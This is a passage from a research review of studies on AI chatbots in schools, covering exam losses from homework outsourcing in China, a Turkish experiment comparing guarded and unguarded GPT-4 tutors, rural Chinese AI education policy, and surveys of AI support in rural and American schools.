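Google is expanding access faster than it is studying these questions. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the company announced worldwide availability of Guided Learning in Google Classroom, its software for managing lessons. Schools that already have devices and reliable internet can start using it at once, without the equipment or monitors that supported the classes in Port Loko. A separate project announced the next day focuses more on teachers. *Empowering Educators and Learners in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Kinoti,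 2026) describes plans by Google, Fab AI and the Gates Foundation to give educators in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa training and tools built on Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models.

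## Chatbots and homework in Chinese secondary schools

In Port Loko, students could not switch Gemini to ordinary chat, and a teacher chose the topic. A teenager doing homework with a free chatbot usually has neither limit. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) found that when students in one Chinese county took up AI on their own, their homework scores rose and their exam scores fell sharply.

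### One county over 30 months

The county is in central China and has more than a million people. In June 2025, its education bureau surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools. Students reported the month they had started using generative AI (programs such as chatbots that produce new text or images) and how many hours a week they used it. Almost nobody had used it in 2022, but about 80 per cent had by June 2025. Doubao and DeepSeek, both Chinese, were among the most popular tools.

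The bureau also provided results from 30 months of closed-book exams, which students take monthly in every subject. It had homework records as well for 18,345 students. Students collect and submit their weekly assignments on a digital platform, so the researchers could measure how long each one took.

They used difference-in-differences, as the study of satellite lessons did. For students who started using AI in a particular month, they measured the change in scores since the month before. They then subtracted the change over the same period among never-users, the students who had not used AI by June 2025.

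### Better homework, worse exams

| Outcome | Time since starting to use AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6 to 10 months | +18% |
| Time per assignment | 6 to 10 months | −30% (from 64 to 45 minutes) |
| Monthly exam score | 6 to 10 months | −20% |
| College entrance exam (*gaokao*) | 2 years or more | −18% |
| High-school entrance exam (*zhongkao*) | 2 years or more | −24% |

The score changes are percentages of the average score among students who were not yet using AI. If those students averaged a hypothetical 450 marks on an exam, a 20 per cent loss would mean that users scored 90 marks less, on average, than they would have without AI.

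The loss on monthly exams equals 1.4 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 8th. This figure is so large partly because it refers to a student's average over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out, so these averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject do. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22 per cent, or 0.84 SD. That figure is fairer to compare with Mindspark's gain of 0.22 SD in Rajasthan, though it is still nearly four times as large.

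Exam scores fell gradually for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students needed time to learn how to have AI do their homework, and that gaps in their knowledge built up. Scores fell most in social sciences such as politics and geography, by an average of 27 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in English and 9 per cent in Chinese.

### Which students lost most

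Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 per cent on monthly exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 per cent. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the losses, though students who care less about school may use it more.

Students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24 per cent and older students lost 17 per cent. Teachers told the researchers that the older students had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI. Boys lost 21.6 per cent and girls 18.4 per cent, mostly because boys used AI for more hours.

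Stronger students lost more than weaker ones. The loss was 24 per cent among students in the top third on a September 2022 exam and 16 per cent among those in the bottom third. To use invented scores, a strong student who would otherwise have scored 110 on the researchers' scale would score 86, and a weak student who would have scored 90 would score 74. Both would know less, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 12.

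In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more from supervised lessons with a chatbot. This is compatible with the larger losses among top students in China if stronger students generally learn more from each hour of work, because they then gain more from a good lesson and lose more by skipping an exercise. However, in a separate analysis of entrance exams in China that controlled for earlier scores and family background, the top third of students lost more than others on the high-school exam but not on the college exam.

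### Students who kept up their homework time

Students who didn't use AI rarely finished an assignment in less than 50 minutes. Strömberg and colleagues therefore classify AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent took less than 50 minutes, and 50 per cent took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing. AI users who finished quickly typically had very high homework scores and very low exam scores.

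Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long, and scored higher on homework. The paper's abstract describes their learning losses as small. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI, so they were not simply the best students.

These students may have used AI to check their work or explain a difficult step, but the researchers inferred outsourcing from speed and scores without seeing any conversations. They also warn that making everyone spend longer on homework might not restore learning, because the students who kept spending as long on it may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn with AI.

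*The 50 Percent Problem* (2026), an essay on the study, rejects the idea that students would benefit from AI if they were taught to use it well. Strömberg told the essayist that only four of the students who had used AI for more than five months spent over 65 minutes on homework. But students did not need to spend that long to avoid large losses. About a fifth of these longer-term users, far more than four people, spent at least 50 minutes. The essay also says that half of all students fully outsourced their homework. The correct figure is half of longer-term users, or at most 40 per cent of all students (0.8 × 0.5).

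The size of the loss remains hard to explain. Faster homework saved students about 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5 to 6 per cent of their total study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20 per cent. Strömberg and colleagues point to psychological research showing that practice questions teach more than other kinds of study. They also think that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other schoolwork. AI may also not have caused all of the fall.

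### Did AI cause the fall?

Students chose when to start using AI. A student who has lost interest in school might start copying homework from a chatbot and also stop listening in class, and comparing users with never-users would then attribute the whole decline in scores to AI. The two groups had nearly identical scores before the users started, which is evidence against a slow decline beforehand, but students could still have lost motivation in the same month they started using AI.

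Strömberg and colleagues answer this by looking at students who were not using AI. If losing motivation often cut a student's average by 20 per cent, some non-users should show such falls too, especially in 2022 and 2023, when most students who lost interest would have had no AI to use. They found only five non-users whose scores fell that far in six months. This is strong evidence that lost motivation does not explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it. AI may also do the most damage to students who were already losing interest.

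In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, gives the more specific example of children left behind by parents who move away for work, as many in China do. These children's results often drop. If they also turn to AI because nobody at home can help, the study's estimate of AI's effect would include the effect of a parent's absence. Demombynes calls the study "careful and rigorous" and expects any such bias to be minor, but says the true effect could be somewhat smaller than estimated. The researchers do not seem to have published a reply, though their paper already includes an argument about non-users.

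The researchers also checked whether teachers had changed their exams in classes with many AI users. On county-wide exams, where every school uses the same paper, the loss was about 23 per cent. The scores of students who never used AI did not vary noticeably with how many of their classmates used it.

The starting dates are less reliable. Strömberg and colleagues relied on students to report them, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told the students to look up when they had registered for each app, but the researchers do not know how many did.

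Some of the reported start dates are hard to believe. The study finds a loss of around 25 per cent by early 2023 among students who said they had started using AI in September 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, and Doubao came out in August 2023. These students may have used a cruder tool, counted an older app that looks up homework answers, or misremembered the date. If they had started later than they said, their loss after five reported months of use should have been unusually small, but it was larger than that of later users. Something other than chatbots may have lowered their scores.

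This matters for the study's finding that the loss after five months of use shrank to 16 per cent by June 2025. The researchers suggest that students or teachers were adapting. But if the early estimates are wrong, the loss may have shrunk by less than the study found.

Across all users, the average loss on each entrance exam was about 7 per cent. The figures of 18 and 24 per cent apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, by June 2023, when Doubao did not yet exist and few students in the county used AI. The monthly exam results are more reliable because they include many more students who started later, when capable chatbots were easy to get.

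### The Turkish experiment with guardrails

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of students choosing for themselves by assigning nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to different kinds of help with mathematics practice. One group had only a textbook. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

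During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, while the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower, according to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*. GPT Base sometimes gave wrong answers, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes students copying them without understanding the material.

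The experiment makes the Chinese result more believable because it shows that easy access to answers can reduce learning even when access is randomly assigned. It cannot confirm the size or duration of the Chinese losses, since students took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice and it covered only mathematics.

GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they scored more than twice as high in practice. A company could therefore make the tool look very successful by reporting only practice scores.

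Safeguards in an AI tool also protect only the students who use it. Strömberg and colleagues note that AI tutoring tools are already available in China at little or no cost, but most students in the county they studied chose general chatbots that give direct answers. A school can lock a tablet to a tutoring mode during a lesson, as in the Gemini trial, but has little control over a student's phone at home.

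### Narrowing the gap by lowering urban scores

Strömberg and colleagues do not report separate effects for rural and urban students, but their data include each student's *hukou*, the household registration that classes a family as rural or urban. Among AI users, 33.0 per cent had a rural hukou, compared with 33.6 per cent of never-users, so students with a rural hukou were about as likely to use AI as those with an urban one. However, a family with a rural hukou may live in a town, and the survey missed about a tenth of the county's secondary students, who mostly live in remote rural areas.

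Family income cannot be used as a proxy for location either. According to the school records, about three-quarters of families have incomes below 1,000 yuan (about $140) a month, which is hard to reconcile with the county's GDP of nearly $6,000 per person per year.

The study makes it plausible that AI could narrow the urban-rural gap by harming urban students. It estimates that AI had lowered the average exam score across the whole county by 9.9 per cent by June 2025. If a remote district with no AI had been behind this county, the gap between them would have shrunk by the same number of points without anyone in the remote district learning more.

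A milder version could occur where rural students have AI but use it less. A girl who can borrow a phone for half an hour a week would be in the group that lost 5 per cent, while a city student with her own phone might be in the group that lost 30 per cent. Lacking a phone or a good connection normally makes it harder to learn with AI, but here it would protect her from the larger loss. Urban students might also lose more because more of them are high achievers.

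Zou (2026), in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*, reports on a mid-2025 survey of more than 8,500 primary and secondary students in seven regions of China. Rural students were more likely than others to use AI to complete homework or write assignments for them, and less likely to use it for creative work. Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, said that many rural children have no parent nearby to guide them and that their teachers know less about AI. The headmaster of a rural primary school in Hunan told Zou that most of the school's students used AI to find answers to difficult homework problems.

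If rural users outsource more of their work to AI, each may lose more than an urban user. Suppose, with invented figures, that rural users lose 25 per cent and urban users 20 per cent. The urban-rural gap would narrow only if the share of rural students using AI were less than four-fifths of the urban share. With equal use, it would widen. Nobody has yet measured which is happening in China.

If the urban-rural gap narrows because city students learn less, some rural students could still gain a real opportunity. Admission to high school and college depends on how well students do compared with others on the zhongkao and gaokao, respectively. A rural student who does not use AI might get a university place because city applicants have learned less. That would expand the student's capability set, even though they know no more mathematics than before.

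### The Doubao trial in rural schools

Chen's trial tests Doubao under close supervision in eight rural middle schools. Doubao was one of the tools students in the county used freely. The researchers drew lots within each school and offered 410 of the 880 ninth-graders daily two-hour sessions between April and June 2026, in the weeks before the zhongkao. They had too few tablets to include half the students.

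The sessions took place during evening self-study. The other 470 students spent the same two hours studying on their own, with a teacher in the room to answer questions. This design avoids a weakness of the Nigerian trial, whose comparison students had no extra sessions. But the Doubao group also had a fixed routine, research assistants watching, and small gifts for completing the steps, so the chatbot alone might not explain a better result.

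The main outcome is students' scores on the zhongkao, a more demanding test than one the researchers might write about their own lessons. If the researchers can get students' answers to individual questions, they will compare results on topics the sessions covered with results on topics they did not. A larger advantage on covered topics would suggest that students had learned the material, while an equal advantage on all topics might come from greater motivation or better exam technique.

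Students in the comparison group could still use AI on their own. If many of them outsource their homework to it, the trial will compare supervised with unsupervised use more than AI with no AI. The researchers plan to ask both groups about their AI use, exam stress, symptoms of depression and plans for further schooling.

They also surveyed students at two urban schools, who were not part of the lottery. The comparison will help show how rural and urban students differ in their results and access to AI, but not how much urban students would gain from the same sessions. The trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.15 SD. Chen has not posted results in the registry.

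### Training students and parents in Shaanxi

A trial in Shaanxi province deals with homework more directly. Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Perform*, plan to cover about 72 third- and fourth-grade classes at 12 schools in three counties. They divide the classes into four groups of 18:

- classes whose students receive training in using AI
- classes whose parents receive the training
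- untrained classes at the same schools
- classes at schools where nobody receives training

Comparing the two untrained groups should show whether the training spreads, for example when a trained student shows a friend how to use a chatbot. This comparison will be imprecise, because only one school in each county has no training at all.

The parent training is especially relevant to the Chinese homework study, which found smaller losses among students who kept up their homework time. The study lists closer parental monitoring as one possible reason. The training also fits national policy. According to Zou, 2025 government guidelines do not allow primary students to use open-ended generative AI on their own for assignments. But training parents may do little for children whose parents work in another province.

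Huang and colleagues plan to test students in Chinese, mathematics and English after six months and to compare the effects on rural and urban students. None of the trials in Rajasthan, Nigeria or Sierra Leone reported such a comparison. But their trial may be too small to show whether rural or urban students gain more. If half of the classes were rural, each trial group would have only about nine rural and nine urban classes, so a moderate difference could easily be due to chance.

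The team has run the first round of training, according to the China Agricultural Policy Research Center's *Research Team of Kaixing Huang Conducts AI-Supported Rural Education RCT in Shanxi* (the title misspells the province). The researchers registered a plan to finish by the end of July 2026 but have not posted results in the registry.

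## AI in rural Chinese schools, studied through capabilities

China's government wants nearly every primary and secondary school to teach AI by 2030. The Ministry of Education set this goal in a November 2024 notice, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*, and repeated it in its *White Paper on China's Smart Education* (2025). *China's AI Education Experiment*, a report in the ChinaTalk newsletter, describes the goal as universal "basic AI access", but the ministry's phrase is "AI education", which mainly means lessons about AI. A village school could therefore meet the goal by teaching how image recognition works, even if none of its students could use a chatbot for help with algebra.

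### What the policy promises rural schools

In the white paper, the ministry predicts that sensible use of AI will "effectively narrow" the gap between urban and rural education. Its most concrete rural example is a programme in which university staff and students help village schools teach the national curriculum, using lessons from a government website. By May 2025, the programme had provided more than 10,000 hours of courses to 60,000 students at 252 rural schools, about 40 hours per school. It resembles the satellite lessons of the 2000s more than it resembles a chatbot tutor.

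The ministry and four other agencies followed this with the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). They promise to help rural and remote schools use national platforms to teach AI courses, and to promote AI in rural schools for independent study. The plan sets no budget for this work and no target for how many rural schools it should reach.

Money is a serious obstacle. According to ChinaTalk, local governments pay about 85 per cent of public education spending, so poor counties have the least to spend on AI. One school in Gansu province reportedly spent two-thirds of its budget on internet fees. In the city of Bengbu, a contract for one company's classroom software works out at roughly 800 yuan per student per year. The satellite programme cost at most 111 yuan per student in total, and prices have risen far less than sevenfold since then.

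ChinaTalk also cites a review that estimates a shortage of 8.5 million computers in rural areas, alongside a government standard of one computer for every 15 students. These figures are inconsistent, because at that ratio 8.5 million computers would serve about 127 million students, more than rural schools have. There may still be a shortage, but its size is uncertain.

### What had reached rural schools by late 2026

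In August 2026, a vice minister of education spoke of "significant progress" in digital education, but Xinhua's *AI should help ensure equal learning opportunities* (2026) gives no figures for it. *让技术赋能教育均衡* (2026), a commentary in the state-run People's Daily, says the ministry has AI pilots in more than 30 provinces, cities and universities, and over 1,000 courses on its national platform. At ten schools in Wuxi, a mountainous county more than 400 km from central Chongqing, over 300 teachers plan lessons with an AI assistant that a well-known city school shares for free. People's Daily's *搭建通往教育公平的“AI管道”* (2026) describes an AI classroom at a remote village school in Yunnan.

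These are success stories that newspapers chose to tell. In Wuxi, the AI helps teachers, so students benefit only if lessons improve. Xinhua's *“AI+教育”，如何“加”出未来* (2026) also reports problems. A teacher in a poorer area said a class of 50 worked in eight groups with at most two devices each, or at least three students per device. A student said some teachers used AI only to make pictures and videos, much like ordinary slides. Guangzhou, meanwhile, has an AI teaching platform that covers more than 1,000 schools and about a million students.

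China Education Daily's *如何提升乡村学生人工智能素养* (2026), a November advice article, suggests ways for rural schools to teach AI with little equipment. A school can play lessons from the national platform while its own teacher pauses them to ask questions, much as village schools did with satellite lessons 20 years earlier. Children can sort building blocks to learn how a computer groups similar things, or act out the training of a model, with some playing the data and others the algorithm. These seem to be good ways to teach children about AI, but they don't provide tutoring.

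None of these reports gives a national count of rural schools that teach AI or use it to teach other subjects. According to the ministry's white paper, every school was online by the end of 2020, so most of the remaining inequality is probably in equipment, teaching and help at home.

### Three primary schools

In *Revisiting Techno-Optimism*, Liu and Zhang (2025) compared these conditions at three primary schools: one in Shenzhen, a rich southern city; one in Anqing, a smaller city they classify as suburban; and one in Shangluo, a rural area in the west. Over six months between February and October 2024, they observed classes and interviewed 15 students in grades 5 and 6, five parents and five teachers. The interviews averaged 48 minutes.

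They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their explanation from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. They labelled passages of each transcript, compared the labels, and grouped more than 100 of them into four kinds of inequality: in policy, between regions, between families, and in students' skills. The table gives an example from each place.

| | Shenzhen | Anqing | Shangluo |
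|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | AI laboratory | Computer room not equipped for AI | A few old, faulty computers |
| Teaching | Specialists in robotics, programming and drones | Some AI in computing lessons | Science teacher who often did not know what to teach, according to a parent |
| Family | Father built a robotics laboratory at home | Mother took her child to a university laboratory | Grandfather could not limit phone use |

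The Shangluo grandfather was looking after a child whose parents had moved away for work. He said the child used a phone to find answers, finished homework quickly, then played games and watched videos for over three hours. Having a phone at home made it easier for the child to avoid work, as AI did for many students in the Chinese homework study.

Wealth may explain much of the contrast. All the Shenzhen students in the sample had family incomes of at least $75,000, and three had family incomes of at least $300,000. Four of the five Shangluo students had family incomes of $30,000 or less. The Shenzhen teacher also described the school as a "key" school with extra government support. An ordinary Shenzhen school with poorer students might look more like the one in Anqing.

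Liu and Zhang interpret their findings through the theory of maximally maintained inequality, which holds that better-off families take up a new educational opportunity first and that the gap closes only when nearly all of them have it. The theory fits the ministry's 2024 notice, which encourages well-prepared areas to start early. But it concerns change over time, and Liu and Zhang visited the schools during only one year, before the notice came out. Their interviews show how unequal conditions were before the policy, but not what the policy did.

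The paper also has errors that make some of the evidence hard to check. Liu and Zhang attribute one quotation to a Shangluo student who appears in their list of participants under Anqing, and another to a Shenzhen teacher who appears under Shangluo. They also write in their discussion that rural schools win money as AI pilot sites and then leave the equipment in storage, but none of the interviews they quote supports this.

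Liu and Zhang recommend, among other things, a 40-hour AI course for primary teachers. Peru's laptop programme also had a 40-hour course, and teachers in its schools later did no better than other teachers on tests of digital skills. A course on how to teach with AI might do more, but its length doesn't guarantee that. Most of the lessons Liu and Zhang describe were about AI, so their study doesn't show how well rural students can use AI to learn other subjects.

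### Joining Bourdieu to Sen

Li and Xu's *From AI access to perceived learning capability in rural schools* (2026) combines Sen's capability approach with the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how families pass on advantages through schools.

For Bourdieu, economic capital is money and what it buys, such as a laptop. Cultural capital includes the knowledge, academic language and study habits that schools reward. Social capital is useful relationships, such as an aunt who teaches physics. Bourdieu also wrote of "habitus", a person's lasting sense, formed through experience, of what is normal or possible for someone like them. One student told Liu and Zhang, "I am not interested in artificial intelligence, and I won't need it." A researcher using Sen's approach would ask whether this student had a real opportunity to use AI and declined it, while Bourdieu would ask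 how the student came to think that AI was for other people.

Li and Xu use Bourdieu to explain why students start with unequal resources, and Sen to explain why equal resources would still not give them equal opportunities. They place teaching between the two. A teacher who shows students how to check a chatbot's answer changes what the students can do with it, which Li and Xu call "mediated conversion".

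The combination explains why the same students so often lack several conversion factors, which a list of the factors does not explain. A family with little money may have a poor connection, parents who left school early, and no relative who can help with physics. These disadvantages are likely to occur together because they have common causes.

But the two theories do not fit together perfectly. Help from parents is cultural or social capital for Bourdieu and a social conversion factor for Sen, so the same questionnaire answer counts as evidence for both. The theories can also differ on what counts as progress. Bourdieu was interested in how schools rank students, and a better way of studying doesn't change anyone's rank if everyone adopts it. In Sen's approach, a student who learns to understand physics has gained something even if every classmate has too. Li and Xu asked about learning,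 not high school places, so their study bears more on Sen's concern than on Bourdieu's.

### Six rural lower-secondary schools

In 2025, Li and Xu studied six schools in three areas of China. All served rural communities and had introduced at least one AI tool in the previous year, so the study leaves out schools with none. The researchers received 542 questionnaires from students in grades 7 to 9 and kept 486 after removing incomplete, inconsistent or ineligible ones. Another 24 came from teachers. Four to six weeks after the survey, the researchers began interviewing 16 students, eight teachers, five parents and three school leaders.

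The schools had three kinds of AI tool. Adaptive platforms chose exercises and gave hints, mostly at school. Automated feedback systems corrected homework and grammar. Students used generative AI, such as chatbots, mostly at home or informally at school.

The main outcome was "perceived AI-supported learning capability". Students rated how well they could use AI to understand difficult ideas, revise work, check answers, solve problems, manage their study, and continue learning on their own. Each student's score was the average of these six ratings, from 1 to 5.

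| Students' situation at home | Average perceived capability | Used AI weekly or more | Reported strong guidance from teachers | Number of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet: stable | 3.39 | 62.0% | 27.1% | 266 |
| Internet: unstable | 2.90 | 46.4% | 24.1% | 220 |
| Family support: high | 3.51 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 125 |
| Family support: medium | 3.24 | 59.2% | 30.4% | 184 |
| Family support: low | 2.87 | 46.3% | 15.8% | 177 |

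Almost half the students had unstable internet at home, although all of China's schools had been online for years. Students with unstable internet were less likely to use AI every week and felt less able to learn with it. One student who shared a device said that when the signal failed, "I just go back to the workbook."

Students with little family support were also half as likely as those with a lot to report strong guidance from teachers. If these reports are accurate, teachers gave the least help with AI to the students who had the least support at home. But students may have described the same lessons differently. A student who is used to discussing schoolwork with parents may notice or remember more of a teacher's advice.

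### Which conditions went with higher scores

The groups in the table differ in many ways at once. To separate these differences, Li and Xu used regression, which estimates how the outcome differs between students who differ on one measure but are alike on everything else in the model. In simplified form:

**predicted score = starting value + 0.228 × teacher mediation + 0.222 × planned use + … + 0.020 × frequency of use**

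Teacher mediation is what teachers do to frame, guide and check students' use of AI. Planned academic use means using AI for a definite learning purpose rather than to finish quickly.

| Measure | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher mediation | 0.228 | 0.139 to 0.318 |
| Planned academic use | 0.222 | 0.148 to 0.296 |
| Confidence in judging AI's output | 0.185 | 0.117 to 0.253 |
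| Stability of home internet | 0.122 | 0.051 to 0.193 |
| Availability of devices | 0.103 | 0.024 to 0.182 |
| Teachers' preparedness | 0.069 | −0.026 to 0.164 |
| School's digital support | 0.053 | −0.031 to 0.136 |
| Frequency of AI use | 0.020 | −0.037 to 0.078 |
| Family educational support | 0.004 | −0.068 to 0.076 |

The model predicts that a student who scores 4 on teacher mediation will score 0.228 points higher on perceived capability than one who scores 3, if both are the same sex, are in the same grade at the same school, and gave the same answers about everything else. The capability score averages six answers, so this difference is noticeable but not dramatic, equivalent to rating one or two of the six questions one step higher (0.228 × 6 ≈ 1.4).

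The order of the coefficients is less certain than it appears in the table. The intervals for teacher mediation and home internet overlap, so the study cannot firmly establish that teacher guidance matters more than an internet connection. The true margins of error are also probably wider than those reported, because the calculation treats students in the same class as independent. But the main pattern does not depend on any one school. When Li and Xu left out each school in turn, the coefficient for teacher mediation stayed between 0.192 and 0.253.

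Frequency of use, measured from 0 (never) to 3 (daily), had no detectable association with the outcome. The model predicts a difference of only 0.06 points in the outcome between a student who never uses AI and an otherwise similar one who uses it daily. Frequent use may still help students by making them better at planning and at judging answers, both of which the model holds constant. The frequency measure also doesn't distinguish students who use AI to understand their mistakes from those who copy from it.

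Family support is more puzzling. Students with high support scored 0.64 points higher on average than those with low support, but the difference almost disappears once the model accounts for the other variables. Perhaps supportive families help by paying for a good internet connection and teaching children to plan their work. Li and Xu rightly avoid this conclusion, because they measured all the variables at the same time and cannot tell which came first.

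### Could good teaching make up for a poor connection?

The coefficients allow a rough comparison of two hypothetical students. The first has excellent internet and devices, scoring 5 on each, but scores only 2 on each of teacher mediation, planned use and confidence in judging output. The second scores 2 on each of internet and devices and 4 on each of the other three. The second student loses 3 × (0.122 + 0.103) ≈ 0.68 points for poorer resources but gains 2 × (0.228 + 0.222 + 0.185) = 1.27 points for the rest, and ends up about 0.6 points ahead.

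This is a pattern among students, and it does not tell a headteacher what would happen if the first student got a better teacher. The model also assumes that one step of guidance is worth 0.228 points to everyone. In the earlier example of two students with the same tablet, the conditions multiplied, so help from a teacher was worth little to a student with no connection. Testing this would require one more term:

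**k × teacher mediation × stability of home internet**

If *k* were positive, guidance would be associated with a larger advantage for students with good internet, so guidance and good internet would be complements. If *k* were negative, the advantage would be larger for students with poor internet, as expected if teachers can make up for what is missing at home. Li and Xu did not estimate *k*. Some of their interviewees described teachers compensating in this way, but Li and Xu say that demonstrating it would take a test of this kind, a comparison over time, or an experiment.

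### A routine for using AI, and a shortcut

In one mathematics class, students had to try a problem before they could see feedback from an adaptive platform. A student from a home with little educational support said, "First we try it ourselves. Then the platform shows the wrong step." The teacher then asked why the step was wrong, and students wrote a sentence explaining the error before moving on. Li and Xu summarise the routine as attempt, feedback, explanation and revision.

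Suppose a student is solving 3(x + 2) = 18 and first writes 3x + 2 = 18. The platform marks that line wrong. The student writes, "I multiplied the x by 3 but not the 2," corrects the line to 3x + 6 = 18, and gets x = 4. If the platform had only displayed x = 4, the student could have copied it and made the same mistake in the next problem. Another teacher asked students to classify each error as a calculation slip, a misunderstood concept or carelessness. A student at that school said this helped her "know what kind of mistake it is, not only the answer".

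A different student had a laptop and stable internet, the equipment that rural programmes usually try to provide. This student pasted drafts into a generative AI tool, asked it to improve them, and usually kept the result "because it is faster". The tool could have explained its changes, but the student had little reason to ask.

Some of the difference between the two students that seems to come from the teacher's guidance may come from the software's design. One student was doing mathematics in class on a platform that pointed out the wrong step, while the other was improving a draft with a tool that would rewrite it on request. In the Turkish experiment, instructing the software to give hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm from ordinary ChatGPT, without changing the teacher.

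The interviews suggest why general chatbots may need more guidance than other tools. A student who used one for physics homework said that without knowing the formula, "I cannot tell whether it is right." Structured platforms also had problems. One student described "too many buttons and reports" and spent more time clicking than learning. A teacher said some colleagues used their school's platform only before exams, and others did not know how to connect it with their lessons.

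### What the questionnaire can and cannot measure

Li and Xu use the word "perceived" because they asked students how well they could learn with AI, and did not test whether those students could solve an equation or spot a false answer. Students who cannot recognise a chatbot's mistakes may feel very confident because they never notice any. Low expectations can also raise the ratings, as they can in satisfaction surveys.

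The questionnaire also had separate questions on devices, connections and skills, so it could not show which opportunities a student could combine. A girl who has to give up sleep to revise an essay with a chatbot might still get a high score.

Some of the associations may arise partly from the questions themselves. One measure asked students how confident they were in judging AI's output, and the outcome included how well they could check its answers, which is nearly the same question. Students who tend to give high ratings would also score well on both, whatever their actual skill. Li and Xu found that the answers fitted the intended groupings well, but acknowledge that this rules out neither problem.

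The direction of influence is also uncertain. Teachers' guidance may make students more capable, or capable students may ask for more guidance and remember it better. A survey at one point in time would produce the same coefficient in both cases.

The yes-or-no entry for whether each student had used AI also disagreed with students' answers about how often they used it. Li and Xu could not work out why, so they dropped the yes-or-no entry. Every student answered the questions about learning with AI, apparently including those who said they never used it, so those students' scores reflect what they imagined they could do.

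Finally, all six schools were rural, so the study cannot estimate the urban-rural gap in AI-supported learning. Urban students might score higher because they have better internet connections, or lower because they have seen more of AI's mistakes. The study can only help identify which rural students are likely to need support beyond an AI account.

### Towards a better measure

Li and Xu recommend studying many more schools by following students over time, observing lessons, collecting student work and platform records, and testing what students have learned. Measuring capability would also require finding out which opportunities students had at the same time. Researchers could ask on several ordinary evenings whether a student had a device, a working connection and a free hour. Separate averages for each are not enough, because a student who has a device on half the evenings and a connection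 on half may have both on half the evenings or on none.

Skill in judging AI would be fairly easy to test directly. Suppose students see 20 chatbot answers, ten of them wrong, and mark the ones they would reject. Counting correct decisions alone would give 10 out of 20 both to a student who accepts everything and to one who rejects everything. A better score is:

**skill = share of wrong answers rejected − share of right answers rejected**

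Both of those students now get 0. A student who rejects eight of the ten wrong answers and two of the ten right ones gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Comparing this score with students' stated confidence would show how far the questionnaire can be trusted. A later test without AI would show whether the students had learned the subject.

To test whether the classroom routine works, researchers could randomly assign it to half of a set of classes that all have the same AI tool. Students in those classes would have to attempt each problem first and explain their errors, while the other half would use the tool as they liked for the same amount of time. If researchers recorded each student's home connection beforehand, they could estimate *k*. If they also included urban classes and gave them the same tests, they could see whether the routine helps rural students more.

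## Unequal support for AI in American schools

By June 2025, teachers were using AI in about 90 per cent of American schools, but staff had received some training in it at only about 64 per cent. These figures come from Campos and Singleton's survey of 1,254 school principals. Their paper, *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), argues that American schools now differ less in access to AI than in how well they support its use. The survey measures poverty but not rurality, so it provides only indirect evidence about rural schools.

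### Adoption and integration

Campos and Singleton separate adoption, which means that a school's teachers use AI at all, from integration, which covers the policies, training, guidance and tools that support its use. A teacher who asks ChatGPT for a lesson plan on a Sunday evening has adopted AI without any help from the school. In simplified form, their model is:

**value of AI to a school = value of casual use + benefit of integration − cost of integration**

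Casual use of AI, such as drafting emails, requires no change in how a school works. Integrating AI takes staff time and money, so a school invests in it only as long as the next hour of training or planning seems worthwhile. If even the first hour doesn't, the school doesn't integrate AI, but its teachers still use it casually. Nearly every school can therefore have AI while many give teachers and students little support.

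The model also assumes that better AI helps schools more if they have integrated it further. Suppose the benefit equals the AI's quality multiplied by the level of integration, and two schools have levels of 3 and 2. If quality doubles from 1 to 2, the first school's benefit rises from 3 to 6 and the second's from 2 to 4. The difference between them doubles, although neither school has changed its level of integration. If rural schools have integrated AI less than urban ones, they would fall further behind each time chatbots improved.

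Campos and Singleton borrow this assumption from research on earlier general-purpose technologies and do not test it directly. They do find that for each standard deviation a school scored higher on integration, its principal was 11.7 percentage points more likely to say AI had improved learning. But principals who believe in AI are probably also more willing to invest in it, and the survey included no student tests.

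Some improvements in AI could narrow the gap between schools. Campos and Singleton count guardrails like those in the Turkish experiment as a form of integration, but a developer can build them into a product for every school. Built-in guardrails would help most in schools where teachers have had no training and nobody checks how students use the chatbot.

### The survey of principals

Campos and Singleton emailed principals at about 73,000 schools between December 2025 and February 2026. They combined the answers into a seven-part index of integration.

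| Part of the index | How a school scores |
|---|---|
| Written AI policy | 0 for none, 1 for a policy, 2 if it covers at least three of five listed topics |
| Student use | 1 if the school encourages it with clear rules, otherwise 0 |
| Teacher use | Share of four dates, June 2022 to June 2025, by which teachers were using AI |
| Principal's own use | Share of four administrative tasks for which the principal uses AI |
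| Expected future use | 1 if the principal expects extensive or routine use within three years |
| AI tutoring | 1 if the school has a licence or contract for a tutoring platform |
| Staff training | 0 for none, 1 for any by June 2025, 2 if the training also met a further test |

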